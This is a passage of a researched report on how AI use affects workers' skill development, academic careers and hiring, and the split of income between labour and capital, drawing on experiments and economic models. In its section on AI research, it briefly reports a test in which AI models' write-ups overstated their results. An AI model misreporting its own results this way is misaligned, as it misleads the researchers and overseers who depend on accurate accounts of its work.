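These groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so better programmers may have asked better questions. The experiment also lasted about an hour, so it can show that people learned less from one task, but not that they would be worse programmers after a year. Shen and Tamkin expect a larger loss of learning with AI agents, which do more of the work without being asked.

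In another experiment, AI helped people learn. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, had undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay about it, with or without AI. Those with AI scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on a test of facts and concepts taken without AI, and the gain remained a week later. The quality of their essays changed little. The two experiments' results may differ because AI is good at explaining what someone has already written down, whereas finding errors takes practice.

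The tool's design also affects learning. Yao describes a trial in high school mathematics by Bastani and colleagues (2025). Ordinary ChatGPT raised students' practice grades by 48% but lowered their grades by 17% in exams taken without it. A version that gave hints also raised practice grades, without lowering exam grades.

The best evidence on working professionals comes from a three-month experiment by Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues (2026), who gave AI to a random selection of 133 patent lawyers at 11 US firms. According to The Signal, a newsletter, AI improved the quality of their work, and juniors gained most. In a later test without AI, lawyers who had used it still outperformed the others by 0.32 standard deviations, enough to move an average lawyer to about the 63rd percentile.

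That lasting gain went to the senior lawyers. Juniors who had used AI did no better on average than juniors who hadn't, but more of them did very well and more did badly. According to Yao, the authors interpret this as AI speeding up learning for some juniors and replacing it for others. All of them produced better work while using AI, so an employer looking only at that work would have missed the difference.

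Yao looked for the same split among 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025. The data don't record who used AI, so Yao measured how closely each person's practice resembled AI-assisted work, with more problems solved at the first attempt and fewer quick corrections. After ChatGPT came out, users whose practice fit this pattern more closely improved slightly less, by about 6% of the average gain for each standard deviation of resemblance.

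Users who had also reached elite contests that ban AI showed no clear effect. Among those who started in the AI era and reached the main university contest, a larger shift toward AI-style practice went with higher team scores, though this could just about be chance. Yao's explanation is that the qualifying rounds, which also ban AI, had already removed people who let AI do their practice. But good programmers also solve problems at the first attempt without AI, and the shift in practice did not closely follow the release of either GitHub Copilot or ChatGPT.

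### Experts who stop practising

The best-known study of experts losing a skill concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and AI can mark suspicious growths on the screen. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced such a system, counting only examinations done without AI. In the three months before the system arrived, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648 examinations.

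The drop of six percentage points is large and unlikely to be due to chance. But the study had no comparison group, so different patients or a seasonal change could explain some of it. Doctors might also have used AI for the patients most likely to have adenomas, which would lower the rate among the rest.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was taken away. They measured how often the doctors found a growth of at least 5 mm:

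| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the rise among less experienced doctors while they had AI was statistically significant. They didn't clearly keep the gain, but they didn't get worse either. Some of them did very few examinations in the last phase (one did 14), so the trial could have missed a modest change. They also gained experience over the two years, which could have hidden a loss.

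The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may therefore be temporary. That is reassuring for a doctor who stops using AI, but a worker who has to use it every day is more like the Polish doctors, and could do worse whenever the system is down or doesn't cover the case. If AI is always available and finds more growths than the doctor would alone, patients may still be better off.

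### What a usage target rewards

People who use AI seem to keep learning when they still attempt the task themselves. Cline (2026) argues that a young lawyer who drafts forty motions to dismiss a case develops an intuition that she could not get from reading forty good ones. Drafting forces her to organise what she knows, notice what she doesn't, and commit to a position. Yao cites an experiment in which AI feedback on their own drafts helped non-experts write better advertisements, while AI-written first drafts made experts' advertisements worse.

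A target for the number of queries doesn't distinguish between these uses. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, the people who repeatedly asked AI to fix their code learned least, but they sent 5 to 15 queries each, which would have put them among the heaviest users in a usage log. Questions about concepts also count toward a target, so workers could meet it in ways that help them learn. But the padding at the Chinese medical-device company suggests that many would choose the quickest way to reach it.

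A target for AI's share of the finished work is worse for learning than a target for output. If AI has to write 80% of a programmer's code, as at the company in Shenzhen, a beginner who writes a function herself for practice risks a poor review. An output target leaves her free to write the function herself, but gives her less time to practise. It can also leave senior colleagues less time to comment on her work, as happened at the software company that doubled its output.

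An employer could require AI and still protect learning by having juniors write the first draft alone and then ask AI to find its faults. The employer could also test them now and then without AI, which would reveal the split among junior patent lawyers that their everyday work hid. No study has compared such a rule with an ordinary target for AI use. The employer would also need to supervise juniors, because in Shen and Tamkin's early trials, between a quarter and a third of the people told not to use AI used it anyway.

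## Academic jobs

Academic researchers spend an unusually long time in low-paid training. In the US life sciences, people typically spend five or six years on a doctorate and then take temporary research posts, often for several more years. Many could earn more elsewhere but accept the low pay, partly for the chance of a permanent university job. The number of those jobs depends little on how many people are training for them.

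### A long queue for few permanent posts

A *postdoc* is a researcher with a doctorate who works on a temporary contract, in principle to learn from a senior scientist. The number of postdocs at US universities rose from 18,101 in 1979 to a peak of 68,500 in 2019, while the number of graduate students roughly doubled, according to the 2025 draft of Ginther and Rosenbloom's *The Economics of Postdoctoral Researcher Positions* (2026). One study they cite found that only 17% of scientists who took a postdoc ended up in a tenure-track job, the kind that can become permanent.

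Research grants pay for 62% of postdocs, so a lab that wins a grant hires people whether or not universities will need more professors later. Between 1998 and 2004 the US government doubled the budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research. Labs took on more students, and the number of new life-science doctorates rose from about 8,500 a year to about 12,000 by 2012, without a matching increase in permanent posts.

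*Study recommends changes to postdoctoral science positions* (Diepenbrock, 2017) reports an estimate that doing a biomedical postdoc costs a person about three years' salary over the first 15 years of their career. If a postdoc is the only way into a permanent academic post, and 17% of postdocs get one, the post would have to be worth about 18 years' salary more than the alternative for the postdoc to break even financially on average. People who accept these odds will do a lot to gain even a small advantage over other candidates.

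Academics gain an advantage in the job market mainly by publishing. *Hope, Signals, and Silicon* (Wang, 2025) cites research on economists in which three articles in the top five journals were associated with a 370% higher rate of gaining tenure. Between the 1970s and the early 2010s, long before chatbots could draft papers, submissions to those journals nearly doubled while the number of articles they published fell, so the acceptance rate dropped from about 15% to 6%.

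### Pressure without an order

Even if a university doesn't require its researchers to use AI, those who don't use it risk losing jobs to rivals if those rivals publish more with it.

Suppose two candidates, Ana and Ben, compete for one post that is worth 100 to each of them. Without AI, each writes four papers, and with it, six. The university hires whoever has more papers and tosses a coin if they are level. Using AI costs each candidate 10, because they have to check its work and they learn less. Their average payoffs, with Ana's first, are:

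| | Ben abstains | Ben uses AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana abstains** | 50, 50 | 0, 90 |
| **Ana uses AI** | 90, 0 | 40, 40 |

Ana gains 40 by using AI whatever Ben does, and Ben gains the same whatever Ana does, so both use it. Together they write twelve papers instead of eight, but their chances are still even, and each is 10 worse off than if neither had used it.

A real committee would look at more than the number of papers. If the only AI user of the two wins with probability *p*, using AI raises a candidate's expected payoff by:

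100 × (p − ½) − 10

That is positive if *p* is above 60%, so even a modest advantage creates the pressure. Both lose only if using AI is a burden. If it saves effort and is worth 10 to its user, both end up with 60, and competing does not harm them. The four extra papers may also be useful to other people.

This counts as competitive pressure rather than required use, unless a department sets a publication target that only AI users can reach.

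### More good letters for the same number of places

Wang applies a similar argument to research assistants who hope to get into a doctoral programme. The journal *Research Policy* published the paper in 2026, and the preprint describes a game in three stages:

1. A professor decides how much to spend on AI and how many assistants to hire.
2. The assistants work for low pay in return for a recommendation letter. The professor can't observe their ability or effort directly.
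3. Doctoral programmes with a fixed number of places choose among the applicants with good letters.

If AI makes every research assistant more productive, more of them earn good recommendation letters. If 200 applicants with good letters compete for 100 places, each has a 50% chance of admission. If 300 do, the chance falls to 33%, even though every applicant has done more work than before.

Wang also expects professors to respond to AI in different ways. Those who want as many publications as possible use it to automate routine work, and any assistants they keep become project managers. Those who want a few outstanding papers hire at most one assistant and train that person to generate ideas. Because AI can produce tidy code and literature reviews for an assistant who made little effort, careful professors base their recommendation letters on original ideas. This could favour students from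 elite universities, who have had more practice developing such ideas.

An assistant who expects less from a letter needs more pay to take the job, so one of Wang's results seems to be reversed. The paper concludes that when a letter loses value, either assistants' pay must fall or their work must become easier. Suppose the work costs an assistant the equivalent of $50,000 in effort and lost earnings, and a doctoral place is worth $60,000 to her. With a 50% chance of admission, she needs at least $20,000 in pay. With a 33% chance, she needs $30,000, unless AI makes the work easier.

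The model also assumes that AI can't do the creative part of research alone, which was a safer assumption in 2025 than it is now. Wang offers no data but suggests tests. If the model is right, the share of research assistants who get into top programmes should stay flat while the number of papers expected of them rises, and recommenders should praise their coding less and their ideas more.

### Hiring when papers no longer prove understanding

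Pal and Park (2026), in *Game theory of academic effort and hiring in the age of AI*, study the next stage, in which universities hire researchers. They have in mind mathematics and other theoretical subjects, where a strong paper used to be good evidence that its author understood the field. Their model assumes that:

- Applicants have high, medium or low potential. Those with high or medium potential choose between studying their field in depth and relying on AI.
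- Deep study costs more effort and always produces understanding. Relying on AI never does.
- High-potential applicants write many papers either way. Medium-potential applicants write many only if they rely on AI, and low-potential applicants write few.
- The university sees only whether an applicant has many papers and whether they pass an interview. Everyone who understands the field passes, and some of the others pass by luck.

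If a university values papers enough to hire someone on their papers alone, everyone relies on AI. A better interview doesn't change this, because no one loses the job by failing it.

If papers alone are not enough to get an applicant hired, several outcomes can be stable. In the worst outcome, nobody studies in depth, so the university knows that anyone who passes was lucky and hires nobody. A single applicant who did study in depth would look like a lucky one, so nobody has a reason to do it. This can happen even if the university values understanding very highly.

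In a better outcome, only high-potential applicants study in depth, and the university hires people who have many papers and pass the interview. Suppose 30% of applicants have high potential, 50% medium and 20% low, and the interview catches 90% of those who don't understand the field. The share of new hires who do understand it is:

0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 86%

The university can do better still if it ignores the number of papers and hires everyone who passes. If medium-potential applicants then study in depth too, the share rises to:

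(0.3 + 0.5) ÷ (0.3 + 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.2) = 98%

This works only if studying is worth the effort. Studying raises an applicant's chance of passing from 10% to 100%, so if the job is worth 100 to the applicant, studying is worthwhile as long as the extra effort is valued at no more than 90. If the interview catches only half of those who don't understand, that limit falls to 50. Pal and Park also simulated applicants and universities that copy whatever has worked for others like them. These populations often got stuck with nobody studying in depth, especially when interviews were inaccurate or AI greatly increased the output of the most able.

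Pal and Park acknowledge that the model rules out learning while using AI. The experiments on programmers and patent lawyers suggest that some people do learn that way. The model also has no fixed number of posts, so one applicant's success never prevents another's, and the rivalry between Ana and Ben is missing. Universities also could not leave every post empty for long, because somebody has to teach.

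A working group in theoretical computer science has proposed that hiring committees read at most three works per applicant and ask for a blackboard talk. In the game, the proposal would help if it brought a lone AI user's chance of winning below 60%. It would help less if AI also improved each candidate's three best papers. The website arXiv, where many scientists post papers before publication, now limits each person to two submissions a month, which still allows far more papers a year than most researchers write.

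### Output, quality and breadth

Researchers who use AI publish more. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi et al., 2026) analyses 2.1 million papers that scientists posted online before publication. It found that AI users' output rose by between 24% and 89%, depending on their field and background, according to *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (Castellacci, Ciarli et al., 2026). The largest gains were in the social sciences and humanities and among people whose first language isn't English. AI can therefore change which candidates are ahead, if some were held back mainly by having to write in a foreign language.

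This evidence concerns voluntary use, which the researchers inferred from the wording of papers. Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet disputed the result in a 2026 comment, and *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity* (2026) defends it against the charge of "stopping-time selection". This problem could arise because scientists count as AI users only once they publish a paper that looks AI-written, and they might have been entering a productive period at that point anyway.

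Hao and colleagues (2026) studied 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. According to Castellacci and colleagues, the study found that scientists who used AI in their research published 3.02 times as many papers as others and received 4.84 times as many citations, or about 1.6 times as many citations per paper. These ratios are too large to be the effect of AI alone, since well-funded labs are probably more likely to use it. The study covers older machine-learning methods as well as chatbots.

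The same study found that AI use was associated with a 4.6% narrower range of topics and 22% less engagement between scientists, as research moved toward areas with plenty of data. By contrast, *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) examined whether topics had narrowed and research had become more uniform after 2022, and concluded that scientific culture has been resilient. The findings may be compatible, because a biologist who adopts machine learning needs a question with plenty of data, while one who uses a chatbot to polish her English can keep her topic.

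The effect on quality looks worse. Complex language used to go with better papers, but Kusumegi and colleagues found that it goes with worse ones among papers written with AI. Castellacci and colleagues also cite an audit of 2.5 million medical papers that found one made-up reference per 277 papers in early 2026, up from one per 2,828 in 2023. Because only about 1.5% of medical manuscripts disclose AI use, hiring committees usually can't tell who relied on it. Authors have a reason not to disclose it, since reviewers rate the same manuscript 0.32 points lower on a five-point scale if they know the author used AI.

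*The unintended consequences of large language models as a labor-augmenting technology in science* (Duede, Gross and colleagues, 2026) explains how AI could lead to weaker papers even if it makes no mistakes. Suppose a paper takes six months to write. In the month an author spends improving a finished draft, they could have written a sixth of a new paper. If AI cuts the writing time to three months, they could have written a third of one, so they have more reason to stop revising early. In the study's model, AI also makes researchers less selective about what they publish if it mainly helps them write up data they already have, but more selective if it mainly helps them find promising projects.

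Higher output doesn't create more permanent posts or more space in leading journals. Castellacci and colleagues cite a simulation in which the first AI users benefit, but acceptance rates then fall for everyone as submissions increase. Junior academics at less prestigious universities lose the most. A candidate who doubles her output may therefore benefit greatly in the first year but no longer have an advantage by the fifth.

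### Narrower jobs within research teams

AI also seems to be changing how research teams divide their work. *LLMs and the Organization of Scientific Work* (Bianchini and Coroama, 2026) studied 117,211 papers published from 2018 to 2025 in *PLOS ONE*, which covers most sciences and requires authors to state who did what. The study compared each year with 2022, adjusting for team size, field and the authors' experience.

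By 2025, the share of a team credited with writing had fallen by 2.7 percentage points, and the share credited with ideas and methods had fallen by 2.6 points. For a team of ten, the drop in ideas and methods means about one fewer person credited in every four papers. The average author took part in about 3.2 of the six broad kinds of work before AI, and in 0.08 fewer by 2025. These changes are small, but most reversed or interrupted earlier trends.

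The changes came almost entirely from teams whose exact line-up had not published together before. Teams that had already published in the same line-up showed little change, perhaps because their roles were settled. However, they wrote only about 13% of the papers, so a small change among them would be harder to detect.

The study measured what happened once AI was available to everyone, but did not observe who used it. It therefore had no comparison group without access to AI, and something else that changed after 2022 could have contributed to the results. Bianchini and Coroama think AI lets one person do work that used to take several and makes it easier for colleagues to hand work to one another. A narrower role could give a doctoral student less practice at the rest of the research process, but it could also make her contribution easier for a hiring committee to identify.

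### When AI supplies the main ideas

On 23 November 2026, the computer scientists Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted an algorithm for finding a minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the points in a network with the lowest total weight. The algorithm runs in time proportional to the size of the network and makes no random choices. Researchers had been looking for such an algorithm for decades. The three wrote that its main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", specifically OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Their own contribution was to verify, simplify and clarify the result, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026).

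In the expertise model, AI did what used to be the hardest task. Whether that lowers the value of the authors' expertise depends on who else could have done the remaining work. A computer can also do part of the checking. *Linear Single-Source Shortest Path, Almost* (2026), a paper on a related problem that cites theirs, comes with files that let a computer check its results. People still have to explain why a result matters and choose what to work on next. All three authors were already experts, so their case doesn't show that a beginner with the same AI could have written their paper.

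The loss may be greater for people at the start of a career. Solving a famous problem used to show a student's ability. Now she might spend three years on a problem that AI solves in a week. If she solves it first, a hiring committee may still wonder how much of the work was hers.

But a network algorithm is unusually well suited to AI, because everyone agrees on the goal and can tell whether a solution is correct. AI has done worse on less clearly defined research. Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) describes a test in which AI models tried to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. One model achieved 15% of the human method's gain and another 2%, and their write-ups overstated the results. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents two unpublished research questions. The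 agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had posed the questions rejected both results.

AI is also a poor judge of research proposals. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested whether models could choose the better AI safety proposal in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with experts' choices 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans and 50% for guessing. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November with newer models, two scored near chance and one below it. These tests cover only AI research, and models that solve famous mathematical problems may soon do better at them. For now, the results suggest that researchers' judgement about what is worth doing has kept more of its value than their ability to solve well-defined problems.

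Technology companies now lead much of AI research, so *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Chesterman and Loy, 2026) argues that universities should concentrate on judging the quality of research, recording where its data came from and checking whether others can reproduce it. Such work could become more valuable as the number of papers grows. But journals seldom pay academics to review papers, and hiring committees reward reviewing far less than publishing. Unless universities and funders created paid posts for this work, it would just be an extra duty for people who already have jobs.

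### Teaching, support staff and university rules

Lecturers' jobs depend more on student numbers than on research grants. AI could save them time preparing materials and marking, but it also creates work, as it did for the Danish teachers who had to look for AI-written homework. Suppose a lecturer with 150 students spends 15 minutes marking each essay, or about 38 hours in total. If she replaces the essays with half-hour oral exams because students can use AI at home, she needs 75 hours. A university that wants reliable grades may therefore need more teaching staff, although it could instead have its current staff work longer hours.

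Support staff are exposed to AI because much of their work involves documents. Chesterman and Loy mention grant applications, ethics proposals and activity reports as tasks that AI can speed up. But if applications become easier to write, universities and funders will probably have more to process. Castellacci and colleagues describe a model by Grafström (2025) in which AI reduces some academic tasks, expands others and adds new ones, such as checking its output and following rules about its use. The likely overall result is more work, but it is unclear whether universities will employ more or fewer administrators.

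Formal rules on AI in academic research mostly concern disclosure. Since 2023, all the major publishers have required authors to say how they used AI, but authors who didn't use it don't have to do anything. Some universities now require students to learn AI skills. Ohio State University announced in 2025 that it would make these skills part of every undergraduate degree, starting with the class of 2029. Under such a rule, lecturers don't have to use AI in their own research, but those who teach the required material can hardly avoid using it in class.

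A university that required all its researchers to use AI would affect some subjects much more than others. Chesterman and Loy point out that many scientists see writing as a way of reporting finished work, whereas in the humanities it is often part of working out the argument. A historian who has to let AI write the first draft could therefore miss some of the thinking that a chemist would already have done in the laboratory. Some mathematicians have pledged to work without AI, so a requirement could also drive people away. Nobody seems to have measured how compulsory use affects academic jobs.

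### Budget cuts and falling hiring

The number of postdocs in the United States had fallen to 65,850 by 2023, about 4% below its 2019 peak. The decline started before ChatGPT was released, so AI can't explain how it began. From 2017, the number of the NIH's main research grants rose by 31% while the number of biomedical postdocs fell by 7%, so a shortage of grants can't explain it either. Ginther and Rosenbloom think postdoc positions became less attractive to scientists. Labs also replaced some postdocs with graduate students, whose number on NIH grants rose by about 5,300 between 2017 and 2022.

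Budget cuts came later. By July 2025 the US government had cancelled research grants worth $6.9–8.2 billion, according to a count that Ginther and Rosenbloom cite. They also estimate that each extra $1 million of federal research funding goes with 0.3 to 0.8 more postdocs in chemistry, chemical engineering and psychology. If the cancelled money would have lasted three years, and every field responded like these three, the loss would be roughly:

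- at least $2,300 million a year × 0.3 = 690 postdocs
- at most $2,730 million a year × 0.8 = 2,190 postdocs

That is very roughly 1–3% of all postdocs. Ginther and Rosenbloom found no clear link between funding and the number of postdocs in biomedicine, the largest field. But their figures come from ordinary changes in funding, and a lab that suddenly loses a grant may have to let people go immediately.

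Other policies could affect academic jobs as much as the cancelled grants. Most US postdocs in the main fields that employ them hold temporary visas, so stricter immigration rules reduce the supply. One forecast predicted 150,000 fewer international students in autumn 2025, and their fees help pay for teaching posts. The NIH also raised its standard stipend for new postdocs by 11% between 2023 and 2025, so a lab with a fixed budget can hire about a tenth fewer.

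Funding cuts and AI can also jointly reduce hiring. A professor who loses a grant may use AI for a postdoc's data analysis, though she would have kept the postdoc if she still had the money. Castellacci and colleagues warn that governments may cut research budgets because academics say AI can do so much of their work. The best way to separate the two causes would be to study labs that kept their funding. If those labs also hire fewer people for work that AI does well, such as coding and data analysis, but not for bench work, then AI is probably reducing academic hiring even without cuts.

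## The division of income between workers and owners

When a professor uses AI for work that a postdoc would have done, the lab spends less of its budget on wages and pays some of it to the company that sells the AI. If many employers do the same, income could shift from people who work to people who own companies, computers and other capital.

### Pay, the labour share and wealth

AI can narrow pay gaps between workers while lowering the *labour share* and increasing *inequality of wealth*. The labour share is the part of national income paid for work, with the rest going to owners of capital. Inequality of wealth is how unevenly people own that capital.

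Take an invented economy with ten people and a total income of 100. Two of them are professionals, who own all the company shares. The other eight own only homes and savings. AI takes over some of the professionals' tasks, which lowers their pay but makes companies more profitable:

| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Pay of each professional | 14 | 12.5 |
| Pay of each other worker | 4 | 4.25 |
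| Company profits | 30 | 41 |
| Income from homes and savings | 10 | 10 |
| Total income | 100 | 110 |

A professional's pay has fallen from 3.5 to 2.9 times that of another worker, and the labour share of income has fallen from 60% to 54%. If every asset is worth ten times the income it brings in, professionals' share of all wealth has risen from 75% to 80%. Including profits, each professional's income has risen from 29 to 33, despite the pay cut. The income of each other worker has risen only slightly, from 5.25 to 5.5.

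### The IMF model

In the International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper *AI Adoption and Inequality*, Rockall, Tavares and Pizzinelli (2025) found the same pattern in a model of the UK economy. They used a survey of 28,588 employees from 2016 to 2020. More than 60% of people in the top tenth by income worked in occupations highly exposed to AI, compared with fewer than 20% in the bottom tenth. Earlier automation of routine work had mostly affected low earners. High earners also owned far more wealth, and held more of it in shares.

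In the model, AI takes over tasks in exposed occupations, which lowers pay there. It also raises output and the return on capital. The researchers measured inequality with the *Gini coefficient*, here on a scale from 0, where everyone has the same amount, to 100, where one person has everything. They compared 2014 with 2048:

| Change | Main version | AI also complements workers | Firms choose how much AI to adopt |
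|---|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient for pay | −1.7 | −0.2 | −3.9 |
| Gini coefficient for wealth | +7.2 | +7.2 | +13.7 |
| Labour share (percentage points) | −5.5 | −5.5 | −10.2 |
| Output | +10.6% | +10.6% | +20.7% |
| Average pay | +0.2% | +0.2% | −0.5% |

In the first two versions, the researchers assumed that AI would move as much income from labour to capital as automation did between 1980 and 2014. In the third, they assumed instead that the cost of adopting AI would fall by 80%, as the price of industrial robots did. Firms then adopt more AI because it replaces expensive workers.

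Owners get nearly all of the extra output in every version of the model. This result depends partly on the assumption that saving doesn't grow enough to bring the return on capital back down. If it did, workers would have more capital to work with and their pay would rise. The model also has no unemployment and no new kinds of work, and nobody can change occupation.

The narrowing of pay gaps is the model's least secure result, since it almost disappears if AI complements high earners. The fall in the US college wage premium is consistent with the model's main version. But among exposed US workers, junior staff lost most, and the model doesn't distinguish junior from senior staff. Like most of this evidence, the model is based on exposure to AI and doesn't cover compulsory use.

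### Acemoglu's formula

Many projections of AI's effect on growth use a formula from Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*. Daron Acemoglu, who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics, made the forecast in 2024:

productivity gain = share of tasks affected × average cost saving

*Productivity* here means output relative to all the labour and capital that go into it. Acemoglu estimated that AI could do about 20% of the economy's tasks, weighted by their value, and that using it would pay off for about 23% of those within ten years. That comes to 4.6% of all tasks. Early experiments suggested that AI cut the labour cost of a task by 27%. Labour makes up a little over half of total costs, so the overall saving was 14.4%. The gain over ten years is:

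4.6% × 14.4% = 0.66%

Acemoglu then lowered the figure to about 0.55% because the experiments had mostly covered easy tasks with a clear right answer. He hadn't changed his mind by June 2026, according to *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

More recent data suggest that Acemoglu's forecast was too low. In the second quarter of 2026, US workers used AI for 6.3% of their working hours and reported that it saved 1.4–2.2% of all hours. Without AI, the assisted work would therefore have taken about 7.7–8.5% of hours, so AI cut the time needed by 18–26%. That is close to Acemoglu's 27%, but AI already assists with more work than he expected after ten years. Because labour makes up a little over half of costs, the productivity gain is roughly 0.7–1.2%.

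If workers are right about how much time AI saves them, and all of that time has turned into output, AI has already raised productivity by more than Acemoglu predicted for the whole decade. Either assumption could be wrong. Executives report much smaller effects. In a survey described by Princeton (2026), 91% of executives said AI had not affected productivity over the previous three years, although 78% of firms used it. Their average estimate was that AI had raised sales by 0.24% over that period, and they expected it to raise sales by 2.25% over the next three years.

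Changing the inputs gives very different forecasts. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) combines Acemoglu's approach with the speed at which earlier technologies spread. It estimates that AI could affect 10% of US output in the short run and 15% within two decades, according to International Center for Law & Economics' *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets* (2026). The table applies Acemoglu's cost saving to those shares, then adds two more generous cases:

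| Scope | Tasks affected | Cost saving | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's forecast | 4.6% | 14.4% | 0.66% |
| Penn Wharton, short run | 10% | 14.4% | 1.4% |
| Penn Wharton, two decades | 15% | 14.4% | 2.2% |
| Everything Acemoglu thought AI could do | 20% | 14.4% | 2.9% |
| Half of all tasks, at twice the saving | 50% | 28.8% | 14.4% |

Requiring AI use would raise the share of tasks affected in the formula, but it could lower the average saving if reluctant workers gain less than workers who choose to use AI.

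*AI Economics* (2026) reports that Anthropic estimated a much higher gain of 1.8 percentage points a year, or 0.7–1.2 points after allowing for failed tasks and new bottlenecks. The company assumed that people use Claude for a task only when doing so is worth the cost. This is reasonable for people who choose to use AI, but a worker trying to reach a usage target may use it whether or not it helps.

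The formula also leaves out AI's effect on research. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* argues that this could be the most important effect, because better research could make productivity grow faster every year. *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes inventions whose effect on growth fades once everyone has them from general-purpose technologies and new methods of invention. The objection is stronger now that AI can solve long-standing mathematical problems.

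Economists disagree about whether national statistics already show a productivity gain from AI. Erik Brynjolfsson saw one in the US data for 2025, when the economy kept growing although employers added only 181,000 jobs (Fortune, 2026). But tighter immigration policy had removed many workers from less productive industries such as farming, which raises average productivity even without AI, as The Nightly's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* points out.

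### Amodei's forecast

In May 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the news site Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years and push unemployment to 10–20%. His assumptions are very different from Acemoglu's:

| | Acemoglu | Amodei |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Ten years, limited by cost | One to five years |
| Scope | About 5% of tasks, across all jobs | Half of entry-level office jobs |
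| New tasks | Left out of the calculation | Too few, or too slow to arrive, to prevent high unemployment |

The two men were also forecasting different things. If AI is only slightly cheaper than the people it replaces, many workers could lose their jobs while productivity barely rises.

Amodei's two figures are hard to reconcile. The Burning Glass Institute counts 31.9 million white-collar jobs in the United States. If a fifth of them are entry-level, losing half of those would put 3.2 million people out of work, about 2% of the labour force, and raise unemployment from about 4% to 6%. For unemployment to reach even 10%, AI would have to eliminate many other jobs too, unless Amodei was using a much broader definition of white-collar work.

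So far, the losses are much smaller than he predicted, at about 11% among young US workers in exposed occupations, but his five-year forecast runs until 2030.

### If AI could do nearly all work

Acemoglu told Lichtenberg that very large productivity gains would need something close to *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task people can. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), Korinek and Suh model how pay would change as AI approaches that point. They rank tasks by how much computing a machine needs to do them. As computers improve, machines can do harder tasks. Production requires some of every task, so the tasks that only people can do limit total output, which keeps pay high.

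This works only while labour is scarce relative to capital. The model starts with 4.6 units of capital per worker, and one unit does as much of an automated task as one worker. If machines can do 82% of tasks, the capital provides 4.6 ÷ 0.82 = 5.6 units per task, and a worker spread over the other 18% also provides 5.6. Past that point, there are more workers than the remaining human tasks need. Some have to compete with machines directly, and everyone's pay falls to what a machine earns. To prevent this, the economy needs:

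capital per worker > share of tasks automated ÷ share left to people

When 90% of tasks are automated, workers stay scarce only if there are more than 9 units of capital per worker. At 99% automation, that threshold rises to 99 units. Korinek and Suh therefore describe a race between automation and capital accumulation.

Pay can also fall before labour stops being scarce. These figures come from putting the paper's starting values into its formula, with capital, output and pay all set to 100 at the start:

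| Tasks automated | Capital | Output | Pay | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 61% | 100 | 100 | 100 | 66% |
| 70% | 100 | 119 | 83 | 46% |
| 70% | 150 | 145 | 124 | 56% |
| 100% | 100 | 131 | 36 | 18% |
| 100% | 1,000 | 1,100 | 36 | 2% |

In the third row, workers earn 24% more than at the start, even though the labour share has fallen, because output has grown so much. In the last row, having ten times as much capital does not raise pay, because no task still requires people.

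In the long run, workers' pay depends on how fast the share of tasks left to people shrinks. If it shrinks by 1% a year, output and pay both grow by about 2% a year. If it shrinks by 9–18% a year, pay still grows, but more slowly than output, so the labour share falls toward zero. (The paper says the labour share approaches one in this case, which seems to be a slip.) If it shrinks any faster, pay collapses. These thresholds depend on the paper's illustrative numbers.

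Korinek and Suh also simulated a world in which machines can do every task within 20 years. Wages rise slightly at first, then collapse before automation is complete. If full automation takes only five years, wages collapse after about three. In another scenario, AI automates many tasks quickly but a few hard ones remain. Wages collapse but start to recover around the ninth year, once enough capital has accumulated. Society could also protect wages by reserving some jobs, such as priest and judge, for people. But if production depends on something in fixed supply, such as minerals, capital can't grow fast enough to keep up with automation, and wages eventually fall even when automation is slow.

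Restrepo, who sits on an economic advisory council at Anthropic, is more optimistic about pay in *We Won't be Missed* (2025). He assumes that AI can do any job but needs costly computing to do it. Suppose the computing needed to do an accountant's work costs $30,000 a year. Her pay can't stay above $30,000, but it doesn't fall to zero, because employing her frees that computing for other uses. Some work may stay human because the economy can grow without more of it. Restrepo suggests hospitality and live performance as examples, but pay there has the same kind of ceiling. As the number of computers grows, output grows with it while pay stays tied to the cost of computing, so labour's share of income approaches zero.

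Even so, total wages in this model never fall below their level before AGI. Workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they produced before. In a competitive market, they would stay outside the zone only if they earned at least as much as they would inside it. Some individuals can still lose, as long as others' gains make up for it.

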